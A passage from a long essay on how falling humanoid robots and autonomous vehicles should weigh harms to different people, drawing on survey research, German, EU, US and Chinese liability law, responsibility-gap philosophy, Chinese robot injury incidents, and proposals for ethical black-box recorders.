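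Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their people's answers were. People in the Western cluster, which includes North America and much of Europe, had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. Those in the Eastern cluster, which includes many East Asian and Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger preference for sparing people who obeyed the law. Those in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America, had a stronger preference for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

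A company that sells one humanoid worldwide has a practical problem, because a weight on harm to children that seems right in Mexico might seem too large in Japan. Templeton thinks a car could load different rules when it crosses a border. A learned controller couldn't switch so easily, because its engineers would have to train a version for each region, or make the weight an input to the network and train the network across the whole range of weights.

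The Moral Machine's method also influenced the answers. Respondents had to pick one of two groups, the deaths were certain, and they couldn't answer that the car should ignore who the people were. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people that third option and found that they mostly preferred the car to treat people equally, whatever their age, sex or status. A company could therefore cite one survey to support putting children first and another to support giving no one priority. The Moral Machine's respondents had also chosen to visit the website, so they weren't a representative sample of any population.

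### Whether people expect robots to follow a different rule

If people expect a robot to behave differently from a human in the same position, copying human judgement into the robot may not satisfy them. Bertram Malle and colleagues studied these expectations in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). In their story, a runaway train is about to kill the four miners on board. A human repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner.

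*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews this research, reports that people found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it wrong. They blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. If this held generally, a manufacturer couldn't count on inaction as the safe default.

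The pattern in the mining story doesn't seem to hold generally. The same review describes an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the kind of agent nor the choice between acting and not acting affected how wrong people thought the decision was. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a later military story in which a drone pilot must either launch a strike that endangers a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot much more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. The human therefore got more leeway for acting than for refraining, the reverse of the mining story. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concludes that the evidence on blaming machines is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

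A robot's appearance also affects how people judge its decisions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* found that people condemned a sacrifice for the greater good more when a creepy-looking robot made the decision than when a human or a robot that didn't look creepy did. The creepier robots got the most approval when they did nothing or refused to sacrifice anyone. This could affect how the public reacts to a humanoid's accident, but the right direction for a robot to fall shouldn't depend on how lifelike its face is.

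Bigman and Gray found earlier that people dislike machines making life-and-death moral decisions at all. Engineers can't build a humanoid that avoids such decisions, but a city can respond to the dislike by keeping humanoids out of crowded places. Most of the stories in these studies involve levers and drones, so they are weak evidence about a robot whose own body could hurt someone.

### Whether a popular rule is a right one

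Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. In the Moral Machine experiment, people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare those of high status. If most people wanted a robot to fall on a homeless man to spare an executive, they would be wrong.

Defenders of surveys can accept this and reply that public opinion bears on legitimacy, meaning whether anyone has the right to impose the rule. A parliament can legitimately pass a mistaken law over the objections of an expert who is right but has no authority to make laws. Shoppers have not agreed to share the floor with a robot that might fall on them, so they can fairly complain if a company picks the rule in private, even if it picks well.

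This reply seems correct, but quick answers on a website are a poor substitute for consent. People also need to hear the reasons for a rule, have some way to object, and be able to change it later. A vote alone wouldn't protect groups that are always outnumbered, such as people in wheelchairs. Legislators can still use surveys to see when a rule will need a lot of explaining. The preference for saving more people deserves some weight because it is widespread and there are good arguments for it, but the preference for saving people of high status deserves none.

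### What Germany decided

Germany was the first country to attempt a full answer for cars. In 2016, its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, led by a former constitutional judge. Two members worked for carmakers and one was president of the German Automobile Club. None came from an organisation for pedestrians or disabled people, who are also affected by the result.

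The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. If it covered humanoids, a robot that let a bystander be injured to protect its own hands would break it. Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

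The last two parts of Rule 9 are hard to reconcile. The commission compared programming that minimises casualties with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. The comparison depends on the programming reducing every road user's risk equally. Even so, the commission kept its ban on sacrificing one person to save several. It thought saving as many as possible might be reasonable when several people are already in danger, but its members couldn't agree and asked for more research.

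The condition about equal measure would exclude most of the priorities a humanoid might have. For example, a rule that steers a falling robot away from children raises the risk to adults. Its supporters could reply that every adult was once a child, so the rule may benefit everyone over a whole life, unlike a rule that favours women or the rich. That is a good reply for people born after such robots become common, but those who were already adults when the robots arrived would never get the benefit.

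The commission shared some of Millar's worry about paternalism. It feared that a state that prescribed the correct ethical response would take life-or-death decisions away from the individual. In Rule 18, the commission required cars that keep learning on the road to meet the safety requirements and not undermine the other rules. It also recommended there that a neutral body collect relevant scenarios to develop common standards and tests.

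### What the German law says

In 2021, the German parliament put part of this into the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

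The act doesn't list those characteristics. An English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex, and physical and mental constitution as examples, which match the commission's Rule 9. The act also neither requires nor forbids a car to harm one person in order to save five, although the commission had spent much of its effort on that question.

If the act applied to humanoids, a penalty three times as large for hitting a child would almost certainly be illegal where lives were at stake. It is less clear whether a robot could use somebody's age only to predict their injuries. The act seems to allow this because it restricts only weighting, but a lawyer could argue that the robot would still be landing on some people because they are young. The commission's ban on "any distinction" is broader and would be harder to get around. The act's restriction applies only when lives are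 in danger, so it wouldn't cover a choice between one person's bruise and another's broken wrist.

A 2022 decree, which the legal website Verkehrslexikon reproduces with later amendments, adds that if a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not rank those people's safety below the occupants'. Some lawyers call this the Mercedes rule. It would outlaw the egoistic setting on Contissa's knob but apparently not the altruistic one, since the decree doesn't stop a car from ranking its occupants lower.

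Manufacturers still have a lot of freedom under these rules. They declare that the vehicle complies, and the federal motor transport authority selects test scenarios based on a catalogue that the manufacturer supplies. The act and the decree apply only to motor vehicles, and allow autonomous ones to drive only in approved areas of public road, so neither covers a humanoid in a shopping centre or a hospital.

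### Rules elsewhere

The European Commission's expert group also dealt only with vehicles. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains 20 recommendations. According to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020), these were addressed to manufacturers and policymakers, among others. For dilemmas, the group recommended shared principles for distributing risk rather than prescribing what a car should do in each crash. Such principles suit a planner that constantly weighs risk, but they don't specify the weights.

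ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations in designing autonomous road vehicles. It covers how designers should make ethical decisions but doesn't specify whom a vehicle should protect, so a manufacturer could follow it and still choose almost any priority.

China published its first governance guidelines for humanoid robots in February 2026, along with a system of industry-wide standards, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The newspaper mentions no rule for choosing between harms to different people. Hong Kong's government told the newspaper that the city has no specific legislation on the use of robots.

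### Dividing the decision

Templeton proposes a special panel of driving regulators. A developer who found an ethical question unclear would submit it with a suggested answer, and the panel would rule. Developers who followed the ruling would not be responsible for the outcome, though whether that is fair to an injured person is a question of liability. The panel would include technical experts, because a ruling could require something the sensors can't do. A rule about age, for instance, would require a car to distinguish a child from a short adult. Templeton points out that if such requirements delayed safer cars, more people could die during the delay than the rule would save.

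He also argues that engineers can't write a ruling directly into a neural network. They can only show it examples of the rule and hope it learns the rule from them. The panel could avoid much of this problem by ruling on how a robot must behave, such as how much extra risk to an adult it must accept to spare a child. Testers could check this without understanding the network, and a company could use any training method whose robots passed the tests.

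Parliament, rather than a panel of this kind, should settle the few questions that concern people's basic standing, such as whether a robot may give a child's injury more weight than an adult's, or a customer's more than a stranger's. Those decisions need public debate and a vote, and they can fit into a page of law. The panel can then set the numbers, publish them with its reasons, and revise them after accidents. Engineers would choose the training method, but they would have to report any number they set themselves that changes who gets hurt in the tests, including numbers they had considered purely technical.

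Owners would keep some choices. A hospital could decide where its robot may walk, how fast, and whether it should wait for a corridor to clear, since such caution usually makes everyone nearby safer. An adult at home could also tell the robot to fall on them rather than on a guest, but could not tell it to fall on the guest instead.

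## Who answers for an injury

A robot can break somebody's arm while following a rule that a parliament has debated and a panel has tested. We may then be unable to fairly blame anybody for the injury. This problem, called the responsibility gap, arises in fewer cases than it first seems to, and the injured person can often get compensation under the law without anyone having to decide who is to blame.

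### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, he argued, but a machine that learns can acquire behaviour that its maker neither wrote nor could have predicted. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), about an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers and the commanding officer didn't control that decision, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

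1. It is fair to blame people for an injury only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine injures someone, its makers and users sometimes had neither.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So it is sometimes unfair to blame anyone.

Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, which leaves society with the gap.

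The second premise is ambiguous. A company can't foresee that its humanoid will roll left onto a particular child, but it can easily foresee that a heavy robot on two legs will sometimes fall on someone. Blame ordinarily requires only the second kind of foresight. If an untrained dog bit a guest at a party, we would blame the owner for letting it loose, even though the owner couldn't have predicted which guest it would bite.

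In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm questions whether humans lack control over these machines. He argues that self-driving cars and military robots don't act independently, because humans set their goals, supervise them and can change how they work. His argument also applies to a company that collects data from its robots and sends them updates. Nobody supervises a robot during the half second it takes to fall, but the company has months to notice how its robots fall and retrain them.

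In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether a weapon does harm even if they don't control its individual decisions. Similarly, a shopping centre manager can control whether a humanoid robot could fall on a shopper, for instance by keeping it in the stockroom on Saturdays. But this doesn't let the manager control whether a falling robot hits the adult or the child. If anyone controls that, it is the people who trained the robot.

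In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that includes demanding reasons and correcting behaviour as well as blaming. We can insist that a company explain a fall and retrain its robot even if nobody there deserves punishment. This is true and useful, but Matthias could accept it and still say that nobody is to blame.

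*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems that are all called a "responsibility gap". In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what the machine did, and in a public accountability gap, no institution has to explain it to the public. In an active responsibility gap, people don't know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm, or can't do it. One gap can exist without another. For example, an engineer may be unable to explain why a network always rolls left, but still be culpable for never having checked which way it rolls.

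### Leaving people out of the reward

Some fall controllers are trained with rewards that leave out bystanders. If a company used one in a shopping centre and its robot fell on a child, this would look much more like ordinary negligence than a gap in responsibility.

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. The invented fleet of 10,000 robots had 120 falls a year in which the robot could not reach a gap between people. Suppose training with simulated bystanders would cut the chance of a serious injury in such a fall from 30% to 20%, preventing 12 serious injuries a year. At $500,000 per injury, leaving bystanders out of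 the training is careless if including them costs less than $6 million a year. Counting the much more common falls beside empty floor, where the robot could miss everyone, would strengthen the case for including them.

In 2014, Goswami and colleagues built a program to steer a robot's fall away from people, so a company could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. Whoever used a laboratory controller unchanged in a crowd would be to blame, not the researchers who trained it.

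Despite the critics' objections, a responsibility gap remains in some cases. Suppose a company trains its robot with simulated people, tests it in hundreds of dilemmas and warns its customers, and the robot then grabs a child in a yellow coat because its network mistakes the coat for a handrail. If no reasonable test would have found this error, the company seems no more to blame than the maker of a medicine with an undiscoverable side effect. Such cases are probably much rarer than injuries that a company could have predicted.

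### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the machine and its maker.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its designers could easily have foreseen that people would cross this way. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been watching her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but the people who left jaywalkers out of the design had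 much more time than she did to consider the danger.

Robot accidents in China show the same tendency. In the People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, 方 (2026) recalls a 2016 trade fair in Shenzhen where a robot smashed a glass booth and the fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers said a worker had pressed forward instead of reverse. The manufacturer said the robot's quality had nothing to do with it. But an engineer had designed the obstacle sensors to switch off when the robot's face mask was open, and the manufacturer said this had happened.

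In November 2025, a performing robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. 羊城晚报's *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026) quotes a museum official as saying that the operator had misjudged the safe distance. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), reports that there was no barrier or cordon and that the family never received the operator's training records. The operator probably did misjudge the distance, but somebody more senior had decided that nursery children could stand within the robot's reach.

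A falling humanoid would put its operator in an even worse position. With about 0.4 seconds of warning, nobody can choose where it lands, and the emergency stop may itself cause the fall. A contract that makes the operator "responsible for safe operation at all times" would blame the operator for an injury they had no way to prevent.

### The kick in Urumqi

A person was probably controlling the robot in the June 2026 kick, although the commenter whom NDTV quoted assumed that it was autonomous. The kick happened on 1 June, Children's Day in China, at the Urumqi Botanical Garden Amusement Park. According to 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report that draws on Chinese media, the park's manager was controlling the robot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause as unknown, so what follows is partly conditional.

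The operator's responsibility is the easiest to establish. If the manager triggered a kick with children in range, that was careless in the ordinary sense. Zhang Li, a law professor, explains in 法治日报's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) that under article 1191 of China's Civil Code, employers are liable for harm that their workers cause on the job. Employers can recover the money only from workers who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This limits when operators have to pay if they are blamed for a system's failure, but it doesn't protect their reputations.

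The park had a duty to keep visitors safe, but there was no barrier. The parents may also bear part of the loss. In an earlier case that 方 describes, a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked over a running child under four and cut the child's brow. The court found that the restaurant couldn't prove it had taken enough care and that the child's guardians had also been careless, so it made the restaurant pay half.

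An integrator is a company that adapts a robot for a particular use. One was involved in Xiangyang and employed the operator, but it is unclear whether one was involved in Urumqi. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed about the Xiangyang case in *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (胡, 2026), thinks the integrator would be directly liable if its worker caused the injury, and the museum would have supplementary liability.

Luo thinks the robot's maker owes nothing unless there is evidence of a defect, but such evidence might exist. At a mall in Linyi in March 2026, a humanoid in the middle of a martial arts routine hit a boy who had climbed over the cordon. Someone from the rental company told reporters that the robot couldn't promptly interrupt a movement once it had received the command. The rental company paid the boy's costs in full. If the robot in Urumqi had the same limitation, the family could argue that a machine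 that kicks at the height of a child's stomach and can't stop promptly has a defective design.

If a separate developer trained the kicking motion, its liability is the least certain. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* explains that product liability applies to AI in physical products, while other AI cases generally require fault unless a statute provides otherwise. A company that sold just the kicking software would therefore probably be liable only if it had been careless.

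To decide whether an AI product is defective, courts should consider its purpose, its ability to learn, its updates, how much control the user has and whether it meets national and industry standards. They should pay particular attention to warnings. Mondaq describes a 2023 case from Taizhou in which a driver lost a claim about automatic brakes that couldn't detect vehicles from the side, partly because the manual disclosed this. That seems fair to a driver who can read the manual, but it would be much less fair to a boy watching a show, so a court should hesitate to apply the same reasoning to him.

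Many people might be accountable for the kick, and existing legal theory is enough to reach most of them. But the family struggled to get anyone to explain it. In *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, 林 quotes the boy's mother or father as saying that another parent had supplied the evidence and that the park might otherwise have denied the incident. 星岛头条's *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026) reports that the park hung up on a newspaper that called about it, and that staff at two city offices said the people in charge were busy. The park did post a video of the robot wearing a sign apologizing and blaming its master, a legendary martial artist. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this is a gap in public accountability, and better robots wouldn't close it.

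### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Progress is uneven, and on 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

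The directive keeps strict liability. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was at fault. This avoids most of the responsibility gap, because the argument for the gap concerns blame, and a company can owe compensation without being to blame.

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so someone hurt by a humanoid could claim against the company that supplied its controller as well as the company that built its body. Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software within their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update.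 Whether a robot is defective also depends partly on its ability to keep learning after the sale. An integrator that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control, perhaps by retraining its fall controller, takes on a manufacturer's liability.

One defence comes close to reopening the gap. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may limit this defence under strict conditions. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a company cannot excuse a defect just because its own tests missed it. The defence might cover the case of the child in the yellow coat, but it should not cover a humanoid that falls on people because nobody included people in its training.

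The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December. A robot that a shop bought in November is still covered by the 1985 rules. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both sets of rules will apply side by side for about ten years.

The directive also does little about a shopping centre that let the robot in or an operator who was careless. Claims against them generally depend on national fault rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, through court orders for evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the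 case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main centrist groups disagree about whether to do so.

Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy adopted on its own, in force since 30 September 2026. The decree gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer.

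The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone can sell it. The maker's risk assessment has to cover behaviour that the machine is designed to develop later. These requirements also affect liability, because a court will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question.

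### American law

The United States has no equivalent statute for humanoids, so an injured person would rely on state law. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) describes the three usual claims against a manufacturer. A manufacturing defect means one robot differs from its design, for example because a sensor was badly wired. A failure to warn means the company didn't adequately communicate a risk it knew or should have known about. A design defect means even a correctly built robot is too dangerous.

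The reward function is part of the robot's design. Under the risk-utility test, which some states use, the injured person argues that a safer design was feasible and that the risks of the existing design outweigh its benefits. Here the safer design could be the same controller, trained with people in the simulation. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the robot is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people don't know how a falling humanoid should behave, but they probably expect it not to harm a child to protect its hands.

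Warnings are a poor substitute for a safer design, since a shopper never sees the manual. They could be more useful in a home, and an article on Mondaq about household humanoids suggests warning buyers that a robot may topple or may not reliably distinguish a child from an adult. The article also raises the question of what counts as "the design" when a robot keeps learning after the sale. One answer is that the company also designed the learning process and chose how far the robot could change before anyone tested it again.

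An injured person can sue the shop, the owner and the operator for negligence, as well as the maker. The operator may be far away. Mondaq reports that a person wearing a headset in California supplies 30% to 40% of the control for NEO, a household humanoid. If that person's mistake injures someone, the operator's employer would normally have to pay. An anonymous operator is harder to hold responsible. A barrister in Hong Kong told The Standard that if someone controls a robot from another country, investigating an accident could be nearly impossible.

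Juries can divide the blame between a machine's maker and its user. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded $329 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, including $200 million in punitive damages. It put two thirds of the fault on the driver and one third on Tesla.

### Moving danger from two people to one

Suppose a humanoid robot is falling towards two people. Its program compares the options and turns it towards a man who would otherwise have been safe. The robot breaks his leg, and he sues. No court seems to have decided a case like this.

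The company might appeal to necessity, the defence that someone did harm to prevent a greater harm. English courts are wary of it when lives are at stake. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a cabin boy to survive. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, more readily allows a person to choose the lesser evil. But it withdraws the defence from people who carelessly created the emergency if they are charged with an offence of carelessness. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner full of innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

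These cases concern people who acted in an emergency. The robot's designers faced no emergency when they wrote the program, and the robot can't plead a defence. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that the designers intended to hurt this man. They knew their robots would hit somebody eventually, but people who design delivery vans know the same about their vans.

A claim for compensation is more likely, and the best guide may be *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910). A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and it battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. That case concerned damage to property, not an injured leg, but the reasoning carries over well. If the robot was right to turn, two people are unhurt because the man was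 injured, and it seems unfair to make him pay for the injury himself.

Article 182 of China's Civil Code fits robots well. It makes the person who created a danger liable for damage that someone causes in escaping it, provided that the response was proportionate. A person who shoved the robot as a prank would therefore be liable for a resulting injury, and the maker probably would be if the robot tripped because of a faulty ankle.

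The man could also ignore the dilemma and argue that the robot shouldn't have fallen in the first place. His lawyer would probably prefer this argument because it avoids the question of whether two people matter more than one.

If the man does challenge the robot's choice, the outcome could depend on which test the court uses for a defective design. The risk-utility test is close to the total-risk principle, because it counts the danger to everyone the design might affect. A program that injures one person instead of two would do well under that test, unless a law forbids the choice itself. Under the consumer-expectations test, the man could argue that no bystander expects a robot to turn towards him.

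If a company's robot compares the possible harms to different people, its records will show that it chose whom to injure. A company whose robot follows a fixed rule, such as always rolling left, can call the injury an accident. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to leave the comparison out. Leaving it out is also a design choice, and courts could remove much of the legal advantage by treating it as one and asking how many injuries each design would cause.

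Insurance would let companies pay people like this man without a dispute over fault, but the market is tiny. 法治日报 reports that China's first insurance payout for this kind of robot, in April 2026, was 5,976.87 yuan for a rented machine that fell over. Luo, the lawyer, points out that insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate a premium.

### What a robot should record

An investigator can reconstruct a choice only if the robot recorded it. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. For a fall among people, these records would matter most:

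| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Camera, joint and force data | What happened, and whether somebody pushed the robot |
| People detected, with positions and uncertainty | Whether the robot had registered the child at all |
| Options considered and their scores | Why it preferred one direction |
| Exact controller version and settings | Which network and penalties were in use |
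| Operator's commands, with times | Whether a human started or could have stopped the movement |
| Changes made by the safety filter | Whether the filter altered the controller's choice |

Most of the learned fall controllers described earlier have no options to record, because the network turns sensor readings directly into movements. An investigator can still load the same version of the controller into a simulator and replay the recorded readings. If the robot's camera feeds the controller, the investigator can then edit the child out of the images and run the replay again. If the robot falls the same way, the child's presence made no difference. If the network has a memory or picks movements partly at random, the robot must also record the network's internal state and random numbers, or the replay may differ from the original fall.

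An investigator needs the reward table, the test results and the reasons for each penalty to find out whether the designers had considered the child, because a replay of the fall won't show that. A company has some interest in keeping these records, because they can also show that it took care.

Storage is not an obstacle, because 30 seconds of recordings take up only about 38 megabytes. A controller that runs 50 times a second and records 100 four-byte numbers each time produces 0.6 megabytes in 30 seconds, and two cameras at 5 megabits per second each add 37.5 megabytes. Privacy is a better objection, particularly in a home, but the robot could overwrite its recordings continuously and keep the last 30 seconds only after a fall or a hard contact.

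The harder problem is who gets to see the data. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and makers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. But these records are meant to show regulators that the machine complies, and an injured person would have to go through a court to get them. The revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect if the company refuses. Chinese courts have a similar power. Under the Supreme People's Court guidance, as reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, if a party withholds electronic data without good reason, the court may accept what the other side says the data would show.

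These powers are useful only to people who can afford to sue. After a car crash in China, the traffic police issue a report that divides responsibility between the parties, and Luo notes that nobody does this for robot injuries. In *機械人傷人誰擔責？*, the Hong Kong legislator Li Kwong-yu calls for high-risk robots to keep records of model versions, updates, sensor inputs and key decisions, so that regulators can investigate without relying on the company's account. A public investigator with that access would probably help injured people more than a new theory of blame would. In the Urumqi case, a log of the operator's commands from those few seconds might have shown whether the manager triggered the kick when the boy was already in range or had started a routine that nobody could stop.
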